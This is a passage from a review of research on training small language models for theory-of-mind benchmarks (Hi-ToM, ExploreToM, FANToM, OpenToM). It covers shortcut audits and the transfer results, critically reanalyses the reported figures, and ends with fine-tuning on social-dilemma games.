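The models trained only on bare ExploreToM stories, but they also improved on versions that a language model had rewritten as natural prose. With reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.4 to 91.7 per cent on the bare stories and from 45.4 to 74.8 per cent on the prose. Mistakes in the prose probably explain part of the difference. A person who checked samples of 100 questions for Sclar and colleagues agreed with 99 per cent of the official answers for bare stories but only 89 per cent for prose.

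### What happened to the reasoning traces

Reinforcement learning affected the reasoning traces of large and small models differently. The 7-billion-parameter models kept their traces about the same length and often tracked who had seen what. The 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its responses by 88 per cent, while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7 to 79.2. In one example, the half-billion-parameter model filled the reasoning section with the placeholder from its instructions, "reasoning process here", and then answered a fourth-order question correctly.

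Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse and report it for models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The term fits the two smallest models better than the 3-billion-parameter one, whose traces got shorter but were rated higher for logic and accuracy. GPT-4.1's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.60 for that model and from 0.52 to 0.72 for the long-context 7-billion-parameter model.

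They also tested whether the traces helped another model. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.5 per cent of the fourth-order questions correctly by itself, 91.8 per cent when given the long-context model's traces, and 77.3 per cent when given those traces without their conclusions. With the 3-billion-parameter model's traces, it answered 76.2 per cent correctly, or 55.8 per cent without the conclusions. These are large effects, but removing the conclusion doesn't always remove the answer. A sample trace in the paper mentions the correct container several times before the last sentence, so GPT-4o-mini could have found the answer without following the reasoning.

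Reinforcement learning left scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, almost unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 92.0 to 91.6 per cent, and the two smallest models lost two to three points. The training therefore did no great harm, but it didn't improve general reasoning either. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the mathematics scores to nearly zero. These models were trained to reply with a single word or phrase, so they may have stopped writing out their working rather than lost the ability to calculate. Sclar and colleagues' supervised model lost only two points, from 69 to 67 per cent, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where a short answer is enough. They also used a learning rate ten times lower, which changes the weights in smaller steps.

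### Seven training mixes

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, reached a much more negative conclusion with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They took 900 training questions from each of three datasets and trained one model on each possible combination of the datasets. They sampled eight answers per question and rewarded each with 0.1 points for the correct layout and 1 point for a correct answer. Their algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO but compares each reward with those in the whole training batch, not just those for other answers to the same question.

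They kept OpenToM out of training entirely, along with FANToM's list questions. In the table, bold marks the datasets each model trained on. The first row shows the original model prompted to reason step by step.

| Training data | Hi-ToM (%) | FANToM, two options (%) | ExploreToM (%) | OpenToM (%) | FANToM lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | **82.9** | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
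| FANToM | 41.7 | **91.5** | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | **85.1** | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | **71.7** | **93.0** | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | **81.2** | 24.0 | **83.2** | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5 | **91.0** | **79.0** | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | **81.2** | **92.0** | **81.1** | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every bold number is far above the first row, and hardly anything else improved. OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent. With 600 questions, chance could move a score by about four points either way, so all seven results are compatible with no change. The experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but not one nearly as large as those on the trained tests. Even on OpenToM's second-order questions about an object's location, which are among the closest to the training material, scores after training were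 between 39 and 46 per cent, compared with 44 before.

Scores on the untrained datasets stayed flat throughout training while scores on the trained ones climbed, so stopping earlier wouldn't have produced a more general skill.

The model's score on FANToM rose from 27.0 to 91.5 per cent, but as many as 46 of those 64.5 points could come from a changed preference between the two answer options. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the original model did much worse than chance. The wrong option describes what someone who had heard the whole conversation would believe, and the model evidently tended to choose it. Reversing every choice would have scored 73 per cent. Sarangi and Salam tried to discourage such a shift by adding true-belief and factual questions to the training set, but the results on the list questions suggest that the model still learned something very limited.

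Those questions concern the same dialogues but ask for a list of every character who knows a piece of information, or every character who could answer a certain question. Anyone who had worked out which characters heard what could answer in either format. After training on FANToM's two-option questions, the model scored 40.9 per cent on the list questions, down from 43.0 before training. Its score rose from 38.0 to 43.4 on who knows the information but fell from 48.0 to 38.3 on who could answer. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned to answer one type of question and had not formed a picture of the characters' beliefs that it could use for other types.

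### Practice at one depth, tests at another

In a further experiment, Sarangi and Salam trained separate models on different orders of Hi-ToM questions, again with 900 examples each.

| Orders in training | 1st order (%) | 2nd (%) | 3rd (%) | 4th (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
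| 4 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

A model that understood nested beliefs should be less accurate with each extra level of nesting, as the model mostly was before training. After training on the first three orders, the pattern reversed, with accuracy rising from 73.3 per cent on first-order questions to 94.2 per cent on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training. Training on the fourth order alone cut first-order accuracy from 65.8 to 35.0 per cent, yet working out what Ada thinks Ben thinks Cleo thinks Dev thinks seems to require being able to work out what Ada thinks.

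A shortcut in the stories explains the pattern. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that 99 per cent of Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions can be answered with a simple rule about where the object was when one particular character left.

The results from Lu and colleagues show the same inversion, although they present the fourth-order scores as successful generalisation. Of the ten models they trained, counting the long-context version, nine scored higher on the unseen fourth order than on the original Hi-ToM, which averages over all the orders. Every untrained model scored lower on the fourth order. Contradictions in Hi-ToM's official answers lower the average and may explain some of this difference, but not gaps as wide as that of the half-billion-parameter model, which scored 70.8 per cent on Hi-ToM and 85.8 per cent on the fourth order. The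 shortcut would also have worked on these fourth-order questions, because Hi-ToM's script generated them.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, looked for transfer between orders in a more controlled setting. They trained small networks from scratch on only first-order Sally-Anne questions, about a million for each level of story complexity. The main network, which had 370 million weights, scored nearly 100 per cent on first-order questions. In stories with three containers, where guessing scores 33 per cent, it scored 56 to 79 per cent on second-order questions and 46 to 69 per cent on third-order ones. They interpret this as spontaneous generalisation to higher orders, without knowledge of the world or general reasoning skills. They add that accuracy fell more from first to second order than from second to third, which fits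 the view that the second order is the big step for children.

Guessing is too weak a baseline for that conclusion. In these stories, the answer to "Where does A think B thinks the object is?" is B's own belief if A was still in the room when B left, and A's own belief otherwise. In the simplest stories, four characters form twelve ordered pairs, and in eight of them the answer is A's belief. In the other four, A's and B's beliefs coincide a third of the time. A network that always gave A's own belief, which answers the first-order question it was trained on, would be right in 8/12 + (1/3 × 4/12), or 78 per cent, of cases, compared with 79 per cent for the actual network.

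For the more complex stories, the same calculation gives between 73 and 84 per cent, while the network scored between 56 and 70. The network evidently did not ignore B consistently, but its scores give no reason to think it had learned to nest one belief inside another. Networks with 1.1 billion weights scored above 80 per cent, which is still within the range that ignoring B would produce.

### How far each test was from the training

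Chan and colleagues tested whether gains carry over to material less like the training data. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ToMi stories, on negotiations over camping supplies, or on both. The negotiation questions ask what each person wants and what each thinks the other wants. They then tested the models on belief questions about FANToM's conversations in five languages. They report improvements of around 10 to 50 per cent, generally largest after training on both datasets, and conclude that varied training helps models generalise.

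They highlight Llama-3.1-8B's score in Chinese, which rose from 30.8 to 51.6 per cent. These questions also have two options, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Training did change how the model answered questions about unfamiliar dialogues, which is a kind of transfer, but it only raised the score from below chance to about chance.

The next table arranges the main results roughly by distance from the training data.

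| What differed from training | Trained on | Tested on | Before (%) | After (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the items | FANToM, two options | FANToM, two options | 27.0 | 91.5 | Sarangi and Salam |
| Deeper nesting | Hi-ToM, orders 1 to 3 | Hi-ToM, order 4 | 34.2 | 94.2 | Sarangi and Salam |
| Question format | FANToM, two options | FANToM lists | 43.0 | 40.9 | Sarangi and Salam |
| Dataset, with similar events | ExploreToM | ToMi | 68 | 95 | Sclar and colleagues |
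| Dataset, with similar events | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7 | 74.0 | Lu and colleagues |
| Dataset, with longer stories and new kinds of question | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59.2 | 61.2 | Sarangi and Salam |
| Dataset, with conversations on other topics | ToMi and negotiations | FANToM in Chinese | 30.8 | 51.6 | Chan and colleagues |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the second-last and third-last rows. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Lu and colleagues tested it on ToMi, where objects are moved while people are away, as in the training stories, and found a gain of 19 points. Sarangi and Salam found a gain of 2 points on OpenToM, where characters have preferences and some questions require a further inference, such as how full a container is. Neither team ran the other's test, so both could be right. In that case,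 the training would have taught the model something that works across datasets of moved-object stories but not much beyond them.

The list questions are an exception to this ordering, since they use the same dialogues as the training but still show no gain. Changing what the model has to produce can apparently matter as much as changing the story.

Teams disagree even about the same pair of datasets, which distance can't explain either. After training on ExploreToM, the model from Sclar and colleagues gained 29 points on Hi-ToM. For the same pair, Sarangi and Salam found a loss of 7 points, and Zhong and colleagues found a loss of 8 with reinforcement learning and 9 with supervised fine-tuning. Sclar and colleagues used a Llama model and 79,700 questions about both bare and prose stories, while Sarangi and Salam used a Qwen model and 900 questions about prose stories only. A skill may carry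 over from one dataset to another only if the training set is much larger and more varied, but the experiments differ in so many ways that the choice of model could equally explain the disagreement.

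## Training on stories with the shortcuts removed

Zhong and colleagues wanted to compare ways of training theory of mind and, like other teams, started with Hi-ToM and FANToM. Their trained model got more than 95 per cent of third- and fourth-order Hi-ToM questions right but only 89.5 per cent of the easier ones, and its reasoning traces made little sense, so they audited eight popular datasets for shortcuts. ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed, and they ran their main experiments on the four that passed.

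### How the audit works

The audit looks for rules and for word cues. To find rules, the researchers show a language model a small sample of questions with answers, balanced across the kinds of question, and ask it to suggest ways of getting the answer without reasoning about minds. They turn each suggestion into a short program, *h*, and run it on other questions from the same dataset. The program counts as a shortcut if

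accuracy(*h*) − *A*₀ ≥ 0.2,

where *A*₀ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. With two equally common answers, a rule has to reach 70 per cent. The difference must also be statistically significant, and the researchers repeat the search three times.

To find word cues, they take a feature *Z* of an answer option, such as its length or its overlap with the wording of the story, and measure how much it reveals about *Y*, whether the option is correct. The measure is mutual information:

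*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *y*) log [*p*(*z*, *y*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*y*))]

Dividing this by the entropy of *Y*, which is the uncertainty about *Y* before *Z* is known, gives a score between 0 and 1. A dataset fails if its average score across the features is 0.15 or more. For example, length scores 0.19 if the longer of two options is right 75 per cent of the time, and 0.12 if it is right 70 per cent of the time.

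Averaging makes this half of the audit lenient, because a dataset with one perfect cue and six useless ones averages 0.14 and passes. The search for rules depends on which rules the language model generates, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that it finds about 80 per cent of simple shortcuts. They call the four remaining datasets "shortcut-free", but this only means they found no strong shortcut. One of the four, ToMATO, has a real cue in overlapping words that is too weak to fail the audit. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) report that a program relying on this cue answers 41 per cent of ToMATO's first-order belief questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

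These are the main rules for the datasets that failed:

| Dataset | Rule | Correct where it applies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Asked about a room, name the only or most prominent one | 98 |
| ExploreToM | Asked about a container, name the last one mentioned | 72 |
| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the last container | 100 |
| ToMi | If the question says "beginning", name the first container | 98 |
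| FANToM | Asked whether someone knows, say yes if the short version of the conversation includes their name | 85 |
| FANToM | Reject any option that says the text "does not provide" the information | 100 |
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the first-named character left | 95 |

The two ExploreToM rules apply to 58 and 42 per cent of the questions, so together they give the right answer to 87 per cent. Those shares add up to 100 per cent, which means none of the questions were yes/no. Lu and colleagues found that about a quarter of ExploreToM's questions are yes/no, so the audit presumably used a subset.

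The ToMi rules are hardly shortcuts. A careful reader who was asked where the apple really is would also give its last location. Neither rule applies to questions about beliefs. Zhong and colleagues say the two rules reach 75 per cent on ToMi as a whole, but they don't explain how the belief questions get answered. The case against ToMi is therefore much weaker than the case against ExploreToM.

### The Hi-ToM rule

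In the earlier melon story, Ada leaves while the melon is in the crate, and Ben, Cleo and Dev then move it in turn. The fourth-order question names Ada first, so the rule's answer is where the melon was when she left. That is the crate, which is correct. Zhong and colleagues report that the rule correctly answers 95 per cent of Hi-ToM questions, and 99 per cent of the third- and fourth-order ones.

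As worded, though, the rule fails on a question like "Where does Cleo think Ada thinks the melon is?" Cleo saw Ada leave while the melon was in the crate, so the answer is the crate, but the rule gives the sink, where Cleo put the melon before leaving. In stories like these, where everyone sees everything until they leave, the correct answer is the object's location when the first of the characters named in the question left. The rule gives the same answer if the character named first also left first, or if nobody moved the object between the two departures.

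*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a script that randomly picks the characters named in each question from the five in the story, and randomly decides whether each character moves the object before leaving. Under that script, in a one-room story with no misleading claims, the rule as worded would get only about 51 per cent of third-order questions and 43 per cent of fourth-order questions right. Either the released questions are less random than the description suggests, or Zhong and colleagues tested a rule closer to the right method than the one they worded.

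The rule also can't explain the strangest result in the earlier training studies. When Sarangi and Salam trained a model on fourth-order questions alone, its first-order accuracy fell to 35 per cent. A first-order question names only one character, so a model using this rule should get it right. A cruder rule fits much better: always name the object's location when the *first person in the story* left. Four of the five characters appear in a fourth-order question, so four times out of five one of them is the first to leave and the rule works. Otherwise the earliest is the second to leave, who has left the object where it was half the time. That makes 80 + 10 = 90 per cent. The same calculation for the other orders gives these figures:

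| Order of question | Crude rule, calculated (%) | Model trained on fourth order only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 39 | 35.0 |
| 2nd | 61 | 52.5 |
| 3rd | 78 | 73.3 |
| 4th | 90 | 85.8 |

Many Hi-ToM stories have several rooms or include false claims, which the calculation doesn't account for, so the match isn't proof. But it shows how a model could do better on deeper questions without representing anybody's beliefs, because the more people a question names, the more likely it is that one of them left at the start.

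### Training on a dataset with shortcuts

To study how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They compared supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, reinforcement learning with a reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning in which the model had to answer directly.

| Training | 3 billion: ExploreToM (%) | 3 billion: Hi-ToM (%) | 7 billion: ExploreToM (%) | 7 billion: Hi-ToM (%) |
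|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All six trained models scored above 93 per cent on ExploreToM but got worse on Hi-ToM. Neither a larger model nor reasoning helped. One would expect these results if a few simple rules are enough for a high score on ExploreToM.

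The reasoning traces also got worse. Two language models rated them for logical consistency, and the average score fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 after it. Ratings for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, but Zhong and colleagues dismiss this gain because a trace with barely any reasoning leaves little room for invented facts.

The drop on Hi-ToM is harder to interpret than they suggest. Hi-ToM failed the same audit, so the model may have scored lower because it had learned ExploreToM's shortcuts, which don't work on Hi-ToM, rather than because it had become worse at reasoning about beliefs. Testing on a dataset that passed the audit would have been more informative.

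### Training on the datasets that passed

The four datasets that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO, and two that combine text with video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. Researchers had worked to remove cues from OpenToM and ToMATO. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) revised 17.8 per cent of the draft stories for *OpenToM* because the wording gave answers away. The attitude questions ask how one character would feel about another moving an object, and a model might assume that a considerate character's actions are welcome. To weaken this link, they randomly changed what the mover believes the other character likes, so a considerate mover can do something unwelcome by mistake. In ToMATO, the wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation, so they are hard to spot by style.

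On OpenToM, the training methods finally gave different results. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the attitude questions separate from the two orders:

| Training | First order (%) | Second order (%) | Attitude (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 45.7 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Supervised | 95.0 | 77.3 | 65 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 92.7 | 79.0 | 36 | 78.7 |
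| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 95.0 | 87.7 | 76 | 89.1 |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by 6 points overall, entirely because of second-order and attitude questions. Without reasoning, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning and didn't change attitude scores, so the reward alone can't explain the advantage. Model size also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 83.0 per cent using reinforcement learning with reasoning and 77.4 per cent using supervised fine-tuning.

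The advantage was smaller on ToMATO (90.0 per cent against 87.9). On the two video datasets, it averaged about 7.5 points in the paper's table (82.2 against 74.8), but the text gives 10.55 points.

There are reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. The supervised models learned from bare answers and gave bare answers when tested, so the experiment doesn't compare rewards with imitation on equal terms. A model trained to copy good reasoning traces might have done just as well. Zhong and colleagues didn't test one because such traces are expensive to collect, which is fair if the goal is to compare methods on a given budget. The reported learning rate for reinforcement learning is also twenty times the one for supervised fine-tuning, and a different setting might have changed the gap.

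The last reason is that the models may have been tested on stories they had seen in training. OpenToM has 696 stories, with 23 questions each, and the training set contained 2,800 questions, or about four per story. Zhong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the training and test stories apart. If they split the data by question, nearly every test story would also have appeared in training. The models could then have learned facts about particular stories, such as whether one character saw another move the banana, and used them to answer new questions. This would inflate the scores of every trained model.

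### Deeper questions, new settings and reversed answers

Zhong and colleagues then made the tests less like the training data. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on first-order questions and tested it on second-order ones. On OpenToM, accuracy rose from 45.7 per cent to 74.3 with reinforcement learning and to 65.3 with supervised fine-tuning. On ToMATO, it rose from 62.2 per cent to 84.8 with reinforcement learning and to 81.7 with supervised fine-tuning.

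Models can answer many of OpenToM's second-order questions with first-order skill alone, so this may not be learning to nest one belief inside another, even though it looks like it. In each story, one character moves an object and another may or may not see it happen. If Joseph sees Sergio move a banana, he knows that it has moved and that Sergio knows this. If Joseph misses the move, he thinks the banana is in its old place and that Sergio thinks so too. Either way, "Where does Joseph think Sergio thinks it is?" has the same answer as "Where does Joseph think it is?" Both of the second-order examples in the paper's appendix work like this. Questions about what Sergio thinks Joseph thinks can require nesting, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for them.

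In another test, GPT-5 moved OpenToM's household stories to a hospital, a museum or an airport but kept their underlying logic. The supervised model fell from 83.1 to an average of 76.0 per cent, while the model trained with reinforcement learning and reasoning fell only from 89.1 to 88.2. The results were similar when settings such as outer space and a medieval castle replaced videos of apartments. The supervised model fell from 74.3 to 67.0 per cent and the reinforcement-trained model from 83.3 to 80.9. So the learned skill doesn't depend much on the setting, at least for models trained with reasoning.

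The strongest evidence that a model isn't using shortcuts comes from stories in which a small edit reverses the answer. GPT-5 changed a few decisive words, such as "like" to "dislike", and checked that the story still made sense. A model that relies on the general look of a story will tend to give the same answer as before the edit.

| Model | OpenToM: original (%) | OpenToM: edited (%) | ToMATO: original (%) | ToMATO: edited (%) |
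|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 46.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| Supervised | 83.1 | 66.0 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

These scores also set a minimum for how often a model got both versions of a story right. A model that is right on 89.1 per cent of the originals and 81.2 per cent of the edited stories must get both versions right in at least 89.1 + 81.2 − 100 = 70.3 per cent of pairs. That minimum is 79 per cent of the stories it originally got right, compared with 59 per cent for the supervised model. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the edits, because Zhong and colleagues found that some of them had left the correct answer unclear.

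### Transfer to another dataset

The tests described so far all take their questions from the same dataset as the training questions, or from a rewritten version of it. For a more demanding test, Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM and tested on two other datasets.

| Training on OpenToM | Tested on ToMATO (%) | Tested on ExploreToM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised | 56.8 | 63.5 |
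| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 70.4 | 71.0 |

They conclude that the skills learned from one shortcut-free dataset remain effective on substantially different benchmarks, but the table supports a more modest claim. Of the two benchmarks, only ToMATO passed their audit, and training on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points. Training on ToMATO directly raised it by 22.5 points, so training on OpenToM produced about an eighth of that gain.

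The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is larger, but the paper itself reports that a program with two crude rules scores 87 per cent on it. A model could improve on ExploreToM by tracking an object's last location more reliably, without getting any better at working out who knows about it. It may well have improved at both, but we can't tell from its score on this dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score by more than 10 points. Reinforcement learning may therefore do better on unfamiliar data largely because it does less damage. OpenToM's questions have short, fixed answers about objects and attitudes, while in ToMATO the model must choose among four thoughts that a character might have had. A model that has learned to produce OpenToM's answers without reasoning could easily do badly when the format changes.

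### What changes in the reasoning

Zhong and colleagues offer evidence that the trained model reasons better. They removed the final answers from its reasoning traces and gave the traces to the original, untrained model, whose score rose from 46.4 to 74.7 per cent on OpenToM and from 67.5 to 82.0 per cent on ToMATO. As in the similar test by Lu and colleagues, though, a trace may contain the answer before its last line. The judges' ratings for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM. They had fallen sharply on ExploreToM, so the choice of training data affects what the model writes.

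In about half of the remaining mistakes, the model lost track of which person or object the question was about, often by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order. In another 15 per cent, it reasoned soundly but chose the wrong option. Adding a reward for correctly labelling whose belief was in question and what it was about raised scores a little further, to 90.6 per cent on OpenToM and 91.9 per cent on ToMATO.

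They also examined where the model directs its attention. Three PhD students marked the sentences that settle the answer in 100 stories. In 89 per cent of the stories, those sentences were among the three that received the most attention in the last layer as the model reasoned and answered. They give no matching figure for the untrained or supervised models, only a few example heat maps, so the effect of training on attention is uncertain. Heavy attention to a sentence also doesn't show that the model's answer depended on it. Patching, as in the studies of false-belief circuits, would be a better test.

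### Training models to write rules

In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, from October 2026, Soyoung Oh and colleagues tried to help models predict what a character will do from what the character believes. The models wrote a single if-then rule before each answer instead of reasoning freely. Oh's team trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on BigToM, Hi-ToM, ToMi and the simplest location questions in OpenToM. Every test used new questions from the same benchmark as the training.

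| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.5 |
| No training, with a prompt to write a rule | 52.4 |
| Supervised: rule and answer | 61.4 |
| Supervised: answer only | 66.7 |
| Reinforcement: free reasoning | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement: rule and answer | 74.2 |

Rule-writing models scored 7.2 points higher than free-reasoning models, with about half as many tokens. But only the rule-writing models had initial training on up to 100 examples per benchmark, with rules written by GPT-5 mini. When Oh and colleagues skipped this training, the advantage fell to 0.8 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from the initial training, or from combining it with the rules. For models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, the gains over free reasoning were mostly larger on Hi-ToM and ToMi, which failed the audit, than on BigToM and OpenToM.

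The reward depends on whether a rule has the right form and the answer is correct, but not on whether the rule makes sense. The smallest model wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket" and then correctly answered that Noah would look in the bucket. Even a reference rule from GPT-5 mini can be wrong. In one published example, Jackson leaves before Charlotte moves some corn, but according to the rule, he will think Benjamin believes the corn is in its new location. Jackson can't know the new location, and the official answer is the old one.

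The researchers then added the trained models' rules to the story and gave both to GPT-4o mini. Rules from models with 3 billion or more parameters generally raised its accuracy, except those from the 3-billion-parameter model on Hi-ToM, and rules from smaller models lowered it. This is closer to giving a hint than to transferring knowledge between models, as Oh and colleagues describe it, because GPT-4o mini's weights don't change and the rule is about the question it has to answer. Some rules contain the answer. One from the 3-billion-parameter model ends "then Noah will look in the bucket". The experiment shows that larger models write more useful rules, but it doesn't test whether writing rules helps any model with a new kind of problem.

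### How the results fit together

Shortcuts explain much of the disagreement among the story-training studies. Lu and colleagues trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM and found that reinforcement learning and larger models offered little advantage. Zhong and colleagues found much the same on ExploreToM. Reinforcement learning and larger models both showed an advantage when the training data was harder to solve with shortcuts.

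However, reinforcement learning doesn't always beat supervised training on cleaner data. On OpenToM's simplest location questions, Oh and colleagues' free-reasoning models averaged 74.1 per cent across the five sizes, while their supervised models averaged 78.1 per cent. Zhong and colleagues found almost no difference on the first-order version of those questions. Reasoning seems to help mainly when a question takes several steps.

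Whether clean data makes a skill carry over to other datasets is much less clear. Sarangi and Salam trained on datasets that failed the audit and found a gain of at most 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they reasonably treated as no improvement. Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM and gained 2.9 points on ToMATO, which they presented as successful transfer. The tests differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they aren't evidence that removing shortcuts made a large difference. Nobody has trained the same model on equal amounts of audited and unaudited data and tested both versions on a third dataset that passed the audit.

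The known shortcuts don't explain every failure. In Sarangi and Salam's FANToM results, the model improved on two-option questions but not on list questions. The published shortcut rules for FANToM apply to other kinds of question, about facts and about whether someone knows something. The model's preference between the two options may have changed, or it may have used a shortcut that nobody has identified, or it may have learned something about beliefs that it couldn't express as a list.

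The amount and variety of training data could matter as much as the removal of shortcuts, which may be why studies of transfer from ExploreToM to Hi-ToM disagree. In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built training data from 6,912 structured social units and reported that performance improved as they added more. Scores in mathematics, science and logic also rose, which suggests that some of the benefit is better general reasoning. A story test can't separate that from better theory of mind.

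These teams trained only models that are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters. In Oh and colleagues' study, the largest model already exceeded 90 per cent on BigToM and OpenToM with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which left little room to measure any gain from a better method. Harder material is scarce, because the datasets that passed the audit stop at second-order questions. Zhong and colleagues found no dataset of deeper questions without heavy shortcuts, so the effect of training on third- and fourth-order beliefs remains untested without such shortcuts.

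## Fine-tuning on social dilemmas: what changes in a model's choices

In the story-training studies, researchers rewarded models for correct answers about what characters believe. Others have fine-tuned models on social dilemmas, where the examples or rewards concern the model's own choices. In *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency*, Lore, Ilami and Heydari (2024) made one of the first claims that such training transfers, concluding that it can pass "some form of theory of mind" from a large model to a small one and that the benefit extends to situations outside the training data. The small model's choices did change in new situations, but it is much less clear that the model got better at working out what other players think.

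### Copying a larger model's choices

Lore and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as the teacher and Llama 2 7B as the student. These were no longer leading models in 2024, but they behaved less erratically than the alternatives and were easier to fine-tune. The researchers combined four games (prisoner's dilemma, prisoner's delight, stag hunt and snowdrift) with five social contexts:

- a summit between the leaders of two nations
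- a meeting between the chief executives of two firms
- a conference where two industry leaders commit to environmental rules
- a discussion between colleagues who want the same promotion
- a conversation between friends looking for a compromise

This made 20 scenarios. The large model answered each one 300 times, with no memory of its earlier answers, and gave a reason for each choice. Lore and colleagues thought these reasons probably didn't reflect how the model had made its choices, but kept them in the training data because they expected the choices to be sensible on average. They then used LoRA to train the small model on the scenarios and the large model's answers.

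Before training, the small model had a lot of room to improve, since it cooperated at similar rates whatever the game or context. In prisoner's delight, where cooperating always gives a higher payoff, it cooperated least when the other player was a friend. The large model's choices depended on both the game and the context.

After training, the researchers tested all three models (large, small and tuned) on the 20 original scenarios and on three kinds of new ones: the originals with different payoffs, the four games in three new contexts (sport, venture capital and sharing a room), and a public goods game for several players.

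They measured success by how much closer the small model had moved to the large one:

improvement = 1 − (*C*_large − *C*_tuned) / (*C*_large − *C*_small)

Here *C* is the number of times a model cooperated in 300 runs. The formula gives the share of the original gap between the two models that training closed. Suppose the small model cooperated 210 times in some scenario and the large model 90 times:

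| Tuned model cooperates | Improvement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 210 times | 0% | No change |
| 150 times | 50% | Half the gap closed |
| 90 times | 100% | Same rate as the large model |
| 60 times | 125% | Overshoot |
| 240 times | −25% | Moved away from the large model |

Averages of this score can mislead, because overshooting raises them. If the small model cooperated 150 times, the large model 120 and the tuned model 90, the score would be 200 per cent, although the tuned model would be as far from the large one as the small model was. Averaging that with a score of zero from a scenario where nothing changed would give 100 per cent, the score for a perfect match. The score also becomes extreme when the two original models behave almost alike, since it divides by the difference between them.

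The October 2024 version of the paper reports an average improvement of 46 per cent for all games, 18 per cent in new contexts and 28 per cent in new games. The abstract of the first version, from August, also gives 46 per cent, but the main text gives 18 per cent as the average for the scenarios used in training, so the averages are best treated as rough.

Results varied between scenarios even within the training set. In the prisoner's dilemma, the tuned model showed no sign of having learned from the large one when the other player was a friend or a rival for promotion. In prisoner's delight with a rival for promotion, imitation made the small model more likely to defect, which loses points in that game, and it ended up defecting more often than the large model. Lore and colleagues couldn't explain this, but suggested that the model may have perceived the context as more hostile.

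### What the copied choices show

A model's cooperation rate doesn't show what it expects the other player to do. Riemer and colleagues found that the large model, Llama 2 70B, could predict a rock-paper-scissors opponent almost perfectly but didn't use the prediction. A student model that copied its moves in that game would have learned nothing about the opponent.

The scenarios also gave the models little to infer about the other player. Each was a single round against a player with no history, so the social context was the only clue to how that player might behave. In the prisoner's dilemma and prisoner's delight, the self-interested choice is the same whatever the other player does. The main paper reports no separate test of theory of mind before and after training, such as false-belief stories or asking the models to predict the other player's move.

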